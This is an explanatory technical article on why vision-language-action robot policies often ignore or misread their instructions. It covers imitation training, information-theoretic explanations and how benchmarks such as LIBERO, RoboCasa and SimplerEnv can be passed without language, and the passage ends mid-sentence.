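# Robot policies that ignore or misread their language instructions

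## What a language-conditioned robot policy is, and three ways it can fail its instruction

A language-conditioned robot policy is a program that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that start from a model already trained on pictures and text and then learn from recordings of robots at work. Many complete more than 90% of their tasks on the usual tests.

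A policy with high scores can still perform a task from its training instead of the one it was given. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm told to put a plate on a cabinet. In its training demonstrations, a bowl went there. The arm grasps the bowl cleanly, follows much the same path as in the demonstrations, and sets it on the cabinet. Someone who had not seen the instruction would count this as a success. The policy still succeeds under many changes of wording and appearance, so it is not fragile in general.

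Several explanations are possible. The instruction may have had no effect on the robot's movement. The policy may have matched the word "plate" to the bowl. Or it may have responded to the sentence as a whole by performing the most similar task from its training. Each problem would need a different fix, and a single video of the robot cannot show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how researchers build and score such policies.

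### Learning from demonstrations

*CLIPORT* (2021), which presents an early system of this sort, writes the policy as a function:

$$\pi(o_t, l_t) \to a_t$$

Here $o_t$ is what the cameras show at time $t$, $l_t$ is the instruction in English, and $a_t$ is the action. In CLIPort, an action is a pair of gripper poses, one for picking up an object and one for putting it down. In most later systems, the policy produces a sequence of actions, each a small shift and rotation of the gripper plus a command to open or close it.

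A robot policy is "conditioned on language" if text is among its inputs, even if the text doesn't affect its output. For some policies, changing the instruction barely changes the robot's actions.

These policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the images and the movements and stores them with the instruction. Training then adjusts the network until its actions resemble the recorded ones. The plainest version goes by the name of behavioural cloning. For $k$ tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give the quantity to minimise as

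$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D^p}\left[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T^p),\,a_t\big)\right]$$

where $D^p$ is the set of demonstrations of task $p$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to time $t$, and $T^p$ is the task as the policy receives it, in practice an encoded instruction. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. It compares movements with movements, and no part of it concerns the text.

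Robot recordings are scarce compared with web text and images, so developers train policies in stages. They take a vision-language model, train it on a large pool of robot data, and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of demonstrations from the robot and tasks at hand. For example, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) took a model already trained on around a million demonstrations and fine-tuned it on about 500 at a time. Many of the failures below appear in fine-tuned policies, so a policy's poor use of language is, by itself, weak evidence about the model it was fine-tuned from.

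Many policies also predict a sequence of several actions at once, called an action chunk. In simulation, Kim and colleagues used chunks of eight time steps, and the robot carried out all eight before the network processed new camera images. A rollout is one complete run from a starting scene, however many chunks it takes.

### The models that recur

CLIPort, which is older than the term VLA, has two streams. The semantic stream takes in the text and comes from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The spatial stream locates where to grip and release.

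Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the name "vision-language-action model" in *RT-2*. They divided each dimension of a movement into 256 intervals, so that an action became a short string of integers, and trained a vision-language model to write that string as if answering a question about the picture. They trained it on both robot data and the original web data. The largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and could issue one to three actions a second.

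OpenVLA is a smaller, public model. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that it has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data. A visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small projector converts these into the format of word vectors, and the language model Llama 2 processes the image and word vectors together. A review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), describes it as the first fully open-source VLA of its size, which is probably much of why so many experiments use it.

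Kim and colleagues made OpenVLA-OFT by fine-tuning OpenVLA with a different recipe. The original model generates seven action tokens one at a time for each time step: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT generates a whole chunk of continuous action values in a single pass.

*π0* (2024) adds a separate component for actions, an "action expert", to a vision-language backbone. The action expert generates chunks by flow matching, which starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts which direction to move it until it becomes a usable sequence of actions. π0's successor, π0.5, is the policy in the plate and bowl example. The version Chen and colleagues measured has about 3.4 billion parameters, including 2.5 billion in the language model and about 430 million in the action expert. They also tested GR00T-N1.7, from a model family that began with a model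 for humanoid robots. Like π0.5, it uses flow matching, and its action head uses features from a vision-language backbone.

SmolVLA builds on SmolVLM, which has 500 million parameters and is the smallest backbone that *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists in its survey of current VLAs. Most of the others have between 2 and 4 billion.

### LIBERO and its four suites

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, and its design affects what a score on it means. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, or how a robot picks up new tasks in succession without losing the old ones, not to test whether robots follow instructions. To separate kinds of knowledge, they made suites of ten tasks in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same, and they recorded 50 human demonstrations for every task.

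- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart. Each task has its own arrangement of the objects.
- **Object.** Every task is to pick up and place one item, such as a bottle of salad dressing that goes into a basket. The item differs from task to task.
- **Goal.** The objects and their positions are the same in all ten tasks, and only the thing to be done with them differs. The designers fixed the scene on purpose, to isolate the learning of new motions from the learning of new objects and places.
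- **Long.** Ten longer tasks, some with two objects to move. They come out of a larger set of 100 mixed tasks.

For studying language, the important difference is between Goal and the other three. In Spatial, Object and Long, as Chen and colleagues point out, the layout usually identifies the task. A policy that has learned which movement goes with each layout does not need the instruction. In Goal, all ten tasks start with the same image, so a policy that ignored the instruction could not determine which task to do and would get about one in ten right.

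The ordinary test is little harder than training. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a training task and its test have the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal, and only the starting positions change slightly. Chen and colleagues measured the average distance of the objects in a test scene from their places in the nearest training scene for the same task. In nine out of ten test scenes, it was at most 0.3 cm in Object, about 1 cm in Spatial and Goal, and 1.7 cm in Long. On this test, Kim and colleagues report average success rates over the four suites of 76.5% for OpenVLA with its original recipe, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. These scores mostly measure how reliably a policy repeats what it practised.

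In an early test of what the text contributes, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instructions with encodings of bare labels such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference. On their measure of how well the robot learned each new task, the labels scored 0.50 and the sentences, in the same encoder, scored 0.48. They concluded that the sentence embeddings did little more than distinguish the tasks. This result deserves limited weight, because the policies were far smaller than today's VLAs and the comparison used the Long suite, where the image alone mostly reveals the task.

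### What counts as success

Each LIBERO task comes with a file that contains the instruction, the region where each object starts, and the goal as a logical formula, called the success predicate. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the predicate is true when the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it. The simulator checks the predicate against the objects' positions and ends the rollout once it is true. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which this happens before time runs out, though some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, instead count the rollouts in which the predicate is true at the end. With physical robots, the experimenter judges success by a rule fixed beforehand, for instance that the named object must end up in the box.

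A predicate of this kind checks only whether the world is in a given state, not how the robot got there or what it was trying to do. A robot that reaches for the plate and drops it scores zero, and so does one that delivers the bowl flawlessly instead. Some researchers therefore also report a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task. This separates clumsiness from choosing the wrong object, but it doesn't detect when the robot takes the right object to the wrong place.

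The instruction and the predicate are also separate entries in the file, and neither has to match what the policy receives. Chen and colleagues found that the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of the benchmark, took the instruction from the file's name. The policy therefore got the old sentence both in tests with reworded instructions and in tests with changed tasks. In the changed-task tests, the simulator scored the new task, so a policy could fail by doing exactly what its instruction said. The published LIBERO-PRO scores for both kinds of test need to be corrected for this error before they are used as evidence about language.

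### Three failures and how to tell them apart

In **language blindness**, the policy uses a vision shortcut, picking its task from the scene alone, so any instruction would lead to the same movement. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for the salad dressing in nearly the usual way when its instruction is a string of random letters.

In a **grounding error**, the instruction affects the robot's behavior, but the policy links some of the words to the wrong object, attribute or place. For example, the robot might take the blue block when asked for the red one, or the bowl on the right when asked for the one on the left.

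**Instruction-keyed retrieval** is harder to recognise. The policy uses the sentence to select one of the behaviours in its training data, without working out what the sentence requires in the current scene. The robot may then carry out a complete, well-executed task that nobody requested. Chen and colleagues, who call the underlying problem "instruction-action binding", saw a familiar behaviour in most of the altered trials they labelled. The policy still uses vision to guide the hand in such runs, and the arm can track an object that has moved 10 cm even when it is the wrong object. Such a policy may have learned a wrong goal, which the safety literature calls goal misgeneralization, or it may only have memorized movements.

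A test for blindness holds the scene fixed and changes the text. If a blank line, a nonsense string and a feasible instruction for a different task (a counterfactual instruction) all produce the same behaviour, the text has no effect. One counterfactual instruction is not enough, because a policy that still performs the source task (the one demonstrated in that scene) may be blind, or it may have matched the new sentence to the original because they share most of their words. Testing sentences less similar to the original helps, because if any of them changes the behaviour, the policy is not blind.

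The part of a rollout one examines also matters. Kim and colleagues mention a task in which a robot must scoop a named ingredient into a bowl. The robot's movements are the same for every ingredient until it grasps the spoon, so those movements don't show whether the policy uses the text.

Distinguishing a grounding error from retrieval requires an instruction whose likely misreading is also absent from the demonstrations. Suppose a policy maps "plate" to the bowl. If it is told to put the plate somewhere that no demonstration put a bowl, it should put the bowl there. A policy that retrieves will instead complete one of the tasks it was trained on, or combine pieces of several. The first object touched could be the same in both cases, so evaluators need to compare the arm's whole path with the demonstrations of every task in the suite.

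Another common test swaps two objects and keeps the instruction the same. A policy with good grounding follows the named object to its new position. A policy that goes to the old position has failed, but the test can't distinguish a blind policy from a retrieving one, because both would go there.

Blindness is the least likely of the three failures in the case of the plate and the bowl. The case comes from the Goal suite, where all tasks share a scene, so a policy without language would be expected to complete only one in ten trials. The same policy completes 96.4% of the ordinary Goal trials, so the words must influence what it does. This one rollout doesn't show whether the policy matched "plate" to the wrong object or the whole sentence to the wrong task.

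## Why imitation training lets a policy do without its instruction

The imitation loss only compares the policy's predicted movements with the recorded ones, so an instruction can affect what the policy learns only if it helps predict the recorded movements. In many robot datasets the instruction hardly helps, because the image already reveals the task.

### How much the instruction adds to the scene

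Let $A$ be the demonstrated action, $S$ the scene and $L$ the instruction. The conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the scene is known. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene, is

$$I(A;L\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,L)=H(L\mid S)-H(L\mid A,S)$$

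The first form measures how much reading the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. The second measures how much seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction, and the two are equal. Since $H(L\mid A,S)$ can't be negative, their shared value can't exceed $H(L\mid S)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If the scene identifies the task and each task has one wording, both $H(L\mid S)$ and the shared value are zero.

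Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, apply this to training. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, the lowest loss a policy can reach with both inputs is $H(A\mid S,L)$, and the lowest it can reach without text is $H(A\mid S)$. If $H(L\mid S)\le\epsilon$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene+text}}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene+text}}+\epsilon$$

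So a policy that ignores the text does worse by at most $\epsilon$. In their example, a drawer is in view, so the instruction is probably to open or close it.

When each scene has only one task, the instruction adds 0 bits of information about what to do. When a scene has ten equally likely tasks, each with its own movement, the instruction adds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. LIBERO's Goal suite is an example of this second case. Uneven data fall in between. If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene show one task and 5% show another, the instruction adds only 0.29 bits.

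Even in Goal, the 3.3 bits apply only at the start of a recording. Xu and colleagues point out that demonstrations with different instructions rarely share similar frames. For example, the task is clear from a frame with the gripper halfway to the wine bottle. If the first tenth of the frames were fully ambiguous and the rest unambiguous, the average would be 0.33 bits per frame. A policy could then predict the actions in most of each recording well without text, but still have no basis for choosing the task at the start.

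The number of different instructions in a dataset is a poor guide to whether a policy needs them to choose the task. If each of 1,000 instructions is recorded in its own room, the instructions have about 10 bits of variety overall but none within a room. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes spurious correlations in large pooled datasets to a similar structure, in which each sub-dataset has little diversity and differs sharply from the others. A policy can then use the background to identify the sub-dataset and narrow down the task.

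In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the disappearance of this quantity "information collapse" and attribute it to the way people collect robot data, with an operator repeating one task in a fixed scene. They go too far in concluding that a model trained on such data cannot, in theory, learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies. Zero information means that training does not reward reading the instruction, but a policy that reads it correctly has the same loss as one that ignores it. Xu and colleagues also go beyond what their inequality shows when they conclude that training ends in a vision-only policy because such a policy is simpler. This may well be true of neural networks, but it is a separate assumption about how they learn.

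A policy's action loss is sometimes noticeably higher without the instruction. On two large collections of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' model reached an action loss of 0.13 without text and 0.08 with it. They describe the two losses as comparable, but the loss without text is about 60% higher, so the text probably helped.

### A worked example with squared error

Suppose a robot must move along a line to one of two objects, at −1 and +1, and the instruction names each equally often. A policy that can't read the text has to give the same output $c$ in both cases, and its average squared error is

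$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2+\tfrac12(c+1)^2=c^2+1$$

The best choice is $c=0$, which has a loss of 1 and sends the arm to the empty space between the objects. A policy that uses the instruction has a loss of 0, so training favors using the text.

Now suppose that the scene determines the target, for instance because one layout always goes with −1 and another with +1. The text-blind policy learns which target goes with each layout and also has a loss of 0. Using the text no longer lowers the loss, even though the instructions are still in the data and are all correct.

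In the first case, many current policies would reach for one of the two objects rather than the midpoint between them. A flow-matching model learns the distribution of demonstrated actions and samples from it, so without the instruction it would pick an object at random and be right half the time.

### The Bayesian form

Bayes' rule gives another way to describe the same competition between scene and text. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, use it to split the policy into two factors:

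$$P(A\mid S,L)\;\propto\;P(A\mid S)\cdot P(L\mid A,S)$$

The first factor is how likely each action is given the scene alone. The second is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. Whenever the instruction conflicts with the scene's usual action, it should shift the policy away from that action.

The first factor determines the most likely action when it favours that action more strongly than the second factor favours any other. Suppose a scene gives 95% probability to moving the bowl and 5% to moving the plate, and the instruction names the plate. A policy that understood the instruction perfectly would give the bowl a second factor of zero and choose the plate. A policy that understood it less well might give second factors of 0.8 for the plate and 0.2 for the bowl. The products are then $0.05\times0.8=0.04$ for the plate and $0.95\times0.2=0.19$ for the bowl, so the policy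 moves the bowl 83% of the time. The plate becomes the more likely choice only if the second factor favours it by more than 19 to 1.

Fang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what people choose to demonstrate. A scene allows many feasible tasks, but the fine-tuning data cover only a few of them, so the scene becomes strongly associated with those few. Lian and colleagues write Bayes' rule with its denominator, $P(A\mid S,L) = P(L\mid A,S)\,P(A\mid S)/P(L\mid S)$. When the scene predicts the instruction, $P(L\mid A,S)$ nearly equals $P(L\mid S)$, so the two approximately cancel and leave $P(A\mid S)$. They add a training term that rewards actions from which the instruction can be recovered.

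Fang and colleagues offer the equation as a conceptual view, and an ordinary VLA has no separate components for its two factors. The training data also don't determine the right-hand side for an instruction and scene that never occurred together, so the policy's behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises.

### The second shortcut: the instruction as a lookup key

So far the shortcut has been to ignore the text. Instruction-keyed retrieval is a shortcut that uses it. To explain how training permits this, Chen and colleagues start from two properties of the LIBERO demonstrations, where $T$ is the task:

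$$H(T\mid \ell)\approx 0,\qquad H(T\mid s)\approx 0$$

The instruction $\ell$ nearly always identifies the task and, outside Goal, so does the scene $s$. They then compare two idealised policies. The grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene, and acts on the result:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big)$$

The lookup policy compares the instruction with the ones in its training data and performs the behaviour that belongs to the nearest:

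$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j d_\ell\big(f_\ell(\ell),f_\ell(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here $f_\ell$ turns a sentence into a vector and $d_\ell$ measures the distance between two vectors. If the demonstrations always pair each instruction with nearly the same movement, both policies fit them.

Goal does not prevent this. Because its tasks share a scene, the instruction provides 3.3 bits at the start, but the lookup policy uses all of them. A label such as "Task 5" would provide the same 3.3 bits, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that labels worked about as well as sentences, though they tested this on Long. High mutual information shows that the action depends on the text, but it does not measure whether the policy understands the text.

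Extending the two-position example shows which data rule out which shortcut. In scene 1 the bowl is at +1 and the plate is at −1, and in scene 2 their positions are swapped. Each entry is the lowest possible squared error when all the listed combinations are equally common.

| Demonstrations | Scene only | Instruction only | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bowl" in scene 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bowl" and "plate" in scene 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
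| "Bowl" in scenes 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Bowl" and "plate" in scenes 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Goal resembles the second row. Only the fourth row penalises both shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' training method adds scenes in which the same instruction requires a different action, and they aim to keep the scene alone sufficient for choosing the action. Where each layout still has only one task, the enlarged data match the third row, and a policy could still fit them while ignoring the text.

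The same reasoning applies to flow matching, which both of the policies they studied use. Training mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $a_0$ to get $a_t=(1-t)a_0+ta$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a-a_0$ under a squared penalty. The best prediction under a squared penalty is an average, as it was for $c=0$ above. Here it is the average direction over all training examples that share the same scene, instruction, partly noisy action and mixing time $t$:

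$$\hat v=\mathbb{E}\,[\,a-a_0\mid s,\ell,a_t,t\,]$$

When the key $k(\ell)$ nearly determines the demonstrated movement, replacing $(s,\ell)$ with $k(\ell)$ hardly changes this average. A network that chooses its behaviour from the key alone can therefore get close to the lowest possible loss.

Object positions in LIBERO vary slightly between demonstrations, so a policy that replayed one fixed path would lose some accuracy, and training still rewards using vision for small corrections. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the pure lookup as an idealisation and allow the scene to affect local execution. They don't claim to have identified the network's actual algorithm.

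### Why more of the same demonstrations do not help

This problem is called underspecification, which means that several solutions do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere. If a grounded policy and a lookup policy have the same loss on one demonstration, they also have the same loss on a hundred copies of it, though the extra copies can make the movement more precise. Telling the two policies apart requires a wider range of actions under a single instruction. Chen and colleagues call this range conditional action support.

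To check whether the policies merely lacked data, they trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original demonstrations for 30,000 steps each. In the Goal suite, success with two objects swapped was 36.0%, 40.8% and 40.2%. In Object, it fell from 39.6% to 23.8% as the data increased. In all four suites, success with swapped objects or a changed task stayed at least 34 percentage points below ordinary success. They trained only one model on each amount of data, so the fall in Object could be chance, but there is no sign of the steady rise one would expect if more data were all the policies needed.

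Rewording the instructions doesn't add the missing distinction either. In the lookup model, each new wording maps to the same behaviour. If one task in one scene has four equally common wordings, $H(L\mid S)$ and $H(L\mid A,S)$ both rise from 0 to 2 bits, because the robot moves the same way whichever wording it receives. The mutual information therefore stays at zero.

Something other than the loss must then determine which solution a network learns. VLAs start from a pretrained vision-language model in the hope that its existing links between words and objects will favor the solution that uses the instruction. Two of the causes below would weaken that advantage.

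### Other proposed causes, and how much is measured

**Many frames for each instruction.** Xu and colleagues note that a demonstration with $T$ frames has $T$ images and $T$ actions but one sentence. This imbalance doesn't by itself make the text redundant, because Goal has the same imbalance and its opening frames are still compatible with any of ten tasks.

**Few text tokens.** A token is a unit the network processes, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) reports that a 224-by-224-pixel image usually becomes 256 tokens, about ten times as many as an instruction. Fang and colleagues say this creates a risk that the text will have little influence, but they did not test it.

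Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, partially support the idea. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) finds that instruction tokens contribute less to action generation in π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 than the dominant image or robot-state inputs, even though the requested target can still be read from the models' internal values. But a small share of attention needn't mean a small effect. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies world action models, related policies that also predict how the scene will change, and finds almost no correlation (−0.010) between attention to the distinguishing words of an instruction and success in following it. Instruction words can also affect actions indirectly, by changing the image tokens. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) replaced only the object's name in the instruction, π0.5's image tokens changed 1.6 to 1.9 times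 as much on the two named objects as on patches with neither. In π0 they changed only about half as much there.

The number of tokens does not by itself determine how much attention the instruction gets. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), action heads that started from the vision-language model's weights gave the instruction several times more attention than heads that started from random weights, though both received the same kinds of input. Some of that attention went to formatting, since the text token that received the most was a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

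**Loss of language ability.** Fine-tuning can overwrite what the vision-language model knew. Lian and colleagues show examples in which their baseline policy can no longer hold a coherent conversation, even when the prompt is only text. These examples don't show that the damage caused the failures to follow instructions, because a policy could lose the ability to converse but keep the links between words and objects that it needs to follow them.

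Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *APT* that the damage occurs because the action expert starts with random weights, learns to act from the image alone, and sends harmful corrections back into the language model. They tested part of this by blocking the corrections. In a simulated pick-and-place test, success rose only from 56% to 58% with unseen objects and fell from 66% to 40% with unseen containers. When they instead trained the action expert on images and actions first and left the corrections unblocked, success was 84% with unseen objects and 92% with unseen containers. This suggests that the action expert's starting state matters more than the corrections themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better language use and how much from better handling of objects.

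### What the theory predicts

The firmest prediction is that policies trained without any text will do nearly as well as ordinary VLAs wherever the scene identifies the task, and will complete about one task in ten in Goal. If they failed everywhere, the claim that the scenes identify the task would be wrong.

The predictions are weaker for ordinary VLAs, because the theory identifies which solutions fit the data but not which one training will find. A policy fine-tuned on data with only one task per scene may still perform that task when the instruction is blank or names another. A policy that has learned all ten Goal tasks must be using the text, so when it fails, it should more often perform a different task that it has learned.

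Chen and colleagues derive more detailed predictions from the lookup model by asking whether each change to a test alters the nearest training instruction and whether it alters the required action. A paraphrase usually alters neither, so success should stay high. Swapping two objects alters only the required action, so the robot should go to the target's old position. A new instruction alters the required action and may also alter the nearest training instruction, so the robot should perform either the source task or another task it knows. In all these failures, the movement should look practised, and the arm should still be able to track an object that has shifted slightly.

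Underspecification can affect single words as well as whole instructions. Every task in LIBERO's Spatial suite moves a bowl, so a policy can learn those tasks without connecting the word "bowl" with bowls. Replacing the word with the name of another object in view should often not change what the robot picks up, even if the policy responds correctly to the words for the bowl's location.

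## Benchmarks that can be passed without language

To measure how much of a benchmark can be solved from images alone, researchers train and test a policy without any instructions. If this text-blind policy scores nearly as well as an ordinary VLA, the benchmark hardly tests language. Blanking an ordinary policy's instructions only at test time instead measures how much that policy has learned to depend on text.

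### Three experiments with the instruction masked

Lian and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, all using a model that joins the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL to a flow-matching action head. They compared the model trained without instructions to the same model trained with them.

In the first, they trained on simulated recordings of a humanoid robot working at a table and tested on 24 pick-and-place tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of household scenes, with 50 trials per task. The text-blind policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the ordinary one in 47.8%. With 1,200 trials per policy, that gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gap varied widely between tasks. The text-blind policy did better in 10 of the 24, including putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it (70% against 46%). It did much worse at moving an object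 from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%) and from a cutting board to a tiered basket (20% against 56%). Those last two gaps are too large to be explained by chance with 50 trials per task, so the text probably helped in a few tasks.

The second experiment used LIBERO, with one policy trained on all four suites. Without text, it scored 90.2% on Spatial (98.8% with text), 99.6% on Object (99.0% with text) and 86.0% on Long (94.4% with text). On Goal, it scored 98.0% with text but 9.8% without it, very close to the 10% that the theory predicts.

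For the third, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested in SimplerEnv, which reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation. The text-blind policy almost never succeeded, while the ordinary one averaged 55.2%. They conclude that the text-blind policy had relied on visual cues, such as lighting or background, that the simulator lacks. That may be right, but the change in appearance can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary policy still worked under the same change. The text-blind policy may have used the background to infer the task, or the recordings may never have allowed it to infer the task reliably, which would fit its higher training loss. A test on unseen scenes from BridgeData V2 would help to distinguish these two explanations.

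Lian and colleagues present these results as evidence that standard VLAs often ignore their instructions, but the experiments support a narrower claim. The policies that succeeded without text were not the ones that had been given it, so a standard VLA may still use its instructions even when it could succeed without them.

### A much smaller policy gives the same result

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, using a policy with only 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language model. When they replaced the instruction with a learned constant, success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while no other suite lost more than 11.2 percentage points. The two text-blind policies score within a percentage point of each other on Goal, although one is more than 80 times the size of the other.

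On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, removing the instruction raised success from 75.8% to 78.5% in plain scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in scenes with random clutter, textures and lighting. Each condition had 5,000 trials, so the gain is larger than sampling error. But training used a single random seed, and a second run might not show the gain.

Their policy includes a small classifier trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features. Given only the first frame and no text, it identified the correct task in 99.96% of the plain RoboTwin trials and 8.6% of the Goal trials. This accuracy is a nearly direct measure of how well the scene identifies the task.

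Lian and colleagues tried to measure the same thing on Goal by testing how well their models could predict the instruction from the image. Their ordinary model's error was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Assigning equal probability to each of the ten instructions would give an error of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for the whole sentence. The much higher error means that the model had become very bad at producing instructions, so it is a poor measure of how ambiguous the scenes are.

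### The common benchmarks, one by one

The scores in the table come from Lian and colleagues, apart from those for RoboTwin, which come from Chen, Yang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks per starting scene | Test scenes compared with training | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | One per arrangement | Nearly the same | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Object | One | Nearly the same | 99.6% | 99.0% |
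| LIBERO Goal | Ten | Nearly the same | 9.8% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO Long | One, except for one scene with two | Nearly the same | 86.0% | 94.4% |
| RoboCasa, humanoid tabletop | Usually one that the scene suggests | Very similar | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | One | Same range of variation | 78.5% plain, 76.1% random | 75.8% plain, 73.4% random |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | One official task, but others are possible | Simulated copies of real set-ups | Near 0% | 55.2% |
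| CALVIN | Many of 34 | Often a new table | None known | Not comparable |

**LIBERO.** Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone, so its weaknesses affect a large literature. The text-blind policy averages 71.4% over the four suites, not far below the original OpenVLA's 76.5%, and beats OpenVLA on every suite except Goal.

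*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) counts nine scenes in LIBERO's task files for the ten Long tasks, so two of the tasks share a scene. A text-blind policy that chose between those two at random would lose about one task in ten, which would lower the ordinary policy's 94.4% to 85.0%. The text-blind policy's measured score on Long was 86.0%. In Object, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), each target has its own set of surrounding objects, which is enough to identify the task.

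**RoboCasa.** Lian and colleagues describe the training data as visually diverse but limited in tasks, and the test scenes and tasks as very similar to those in training. They use 24 tabletop tasks, while other papers use the same benchmark name for 24 kitchen tasks, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

The usual WidowX test in **SimplerEnv** has four tasks: putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one, and an eggplant in a basket. Each task has its own objects, so a policy trained on these scenes would not need text. Jiang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this by training a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations recorded around the official starting positions. Together, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, the best-known VLA in their comparison, had a reported score of 92.

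With the standard training data, SimplerEnv is a better test of language, because those recordings include both stacking orders for the coloured blocks. Jiang and colleagues reversed the instruction from green on yellow to yellow on green. X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of trials with the official order and 53.1% with the reversed one. A policy that ignored the text would behave the same under both instructions, so its two success rates couldn't add up to more than 100%. X-VLA's add up to 112.8%, so it must have used the text if the simulator scored the order that was asked for. It may not have, because the description of the test also lists the success check among the things held fixed.

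**CALVIN** is a benchmark with four versions of a table with a drawer, blocks and other objects. *OASIS* (2026) describes CALVIN's training data as about 24 hours of an operator playing with these objects, and its test as 1,000 chains of five commands drawn from 34 tasks. A text-blind policy should do badly, since the same table serves many commands. But the task can be inferred from some of the training data without reading the command. Jiang and colleagues found that the labelled segments often begin partway through a movement, for example with the gripper already above the block it is about to lift.

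*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) lists CALVIN, RLBench and Meta-World as benchmarks whose design does not force policies to rely on language. It gives no scores on any of the three for policies that don't receive the instructions, and the description seems too harsh for CALVIN.

### Passing with a task number

A text-blind policy fails Goal, but a policy can pass it without language if it is given the task's number. Jiang and colleagues built a policy with about 90 million parameters and no language encoder. It used the task's number to look up a learned vector for that task. The vectors started out random, so nothing in them connected "bowl" in one task with "bowl" in another. The policy scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long.

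These scores come from the best of several saved versions of the policy, chosen by their scores on the test itself. The versions from the end of training averaged 95.1% over the four suites instead of 97.6%, and scored 94.8% on Goal. Either way, this deliberately built version of the lookup policy from the theory did about as well on Goal as a modern VLA, although it had no way to understand a sentence.

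On other benchmarks the same design did worse. It completed an average of 3.2 out of 5 commands on CALVIN's most common test, where the best published policy completes 4.8, and it succeeded in about 60% of RoboTwin trials, against 96% for the best. Jiang and colleagues count RoboTwin as free of the shortcut, meaning that a simple policy can't reach a top score. That is a fair test of difficulty but not of language, since the other group's policy did slightly better on RoboTwin with no instruction at all. RoboTwin is hard because of how the robot has to handle objects. On the RoboCasa kitchen tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so no policy needed an instruction to identify its task, and success was still only 18.8%.

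### Several tasks in one scene

To make the instruction necessary, a benchmark needs several feasible tasks that start from the same scene. Suppose there are $k$ of them, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a text-blind policy achieves goal $i$. The policy behaves the same way whichever instruction it is given, so if no two goals can be achieved in one rollout, the probabilities add up to at most 1. Its average success is then

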